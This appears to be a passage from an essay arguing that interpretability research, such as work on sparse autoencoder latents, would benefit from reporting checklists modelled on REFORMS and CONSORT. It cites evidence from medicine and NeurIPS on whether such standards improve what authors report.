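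REFORMS is much broader. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from several fields, agreed on its 32 items. Authors should state what percentage of the data is missing, which samples they excluded and why, how they handled corrupt samples, and every change they made to the raw data, preferably in a flow chart. These details cover much the same information as the sample record.

The REFORMS checklist covers research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. A study that uses SAE latents to learn about proteins might qualify, but a paper on a new way to train SAEs is methods research, which is outside its scope. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that parts of the checklist could still help with such research. An interpretability version would have to apply the questions about samples to latents, tokens and layers as well. It would also need a question about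 fallbacks, which REFORMS doesn't specifically mention.

Authors can report all this without making papers too long to read. REFORMS lets authors and referees decide which items are relevant, and most of the detail can go in a file. The paper itself needs the coverage and second figure beside each main average, and a sentence on any setting that reverses the result. Details scattered through the text also take readers time to find. When Hopewell and colleagues looked for information missing from flow diagrams, the search took a median of six minutes per paper, and much of the information wasn't there.

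The best evidence that reporting standards work comes from medicine. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than journals that didn't. The guideline may not be the cause, since journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors.

In 2018, about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with the code and data needed to reproduce them, according to Kapoor and colleagues. In 2019, after the conference introduced a checklist, over 75 per cent did. There was no comparison group, and sharing code may have been growing more common anyway.

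Both studies measured what authors reported, not whether their results were right. The most direct evidence from interpretability is Noël's account of a single project, in which Noël withdrew five claims and disproved two more proposed mechanisms. Each had been statistically significant on a small amount of text. In every case, Noël's own review of the numbers missed the problem, and a check borrowed from an existing standard later exposed it.
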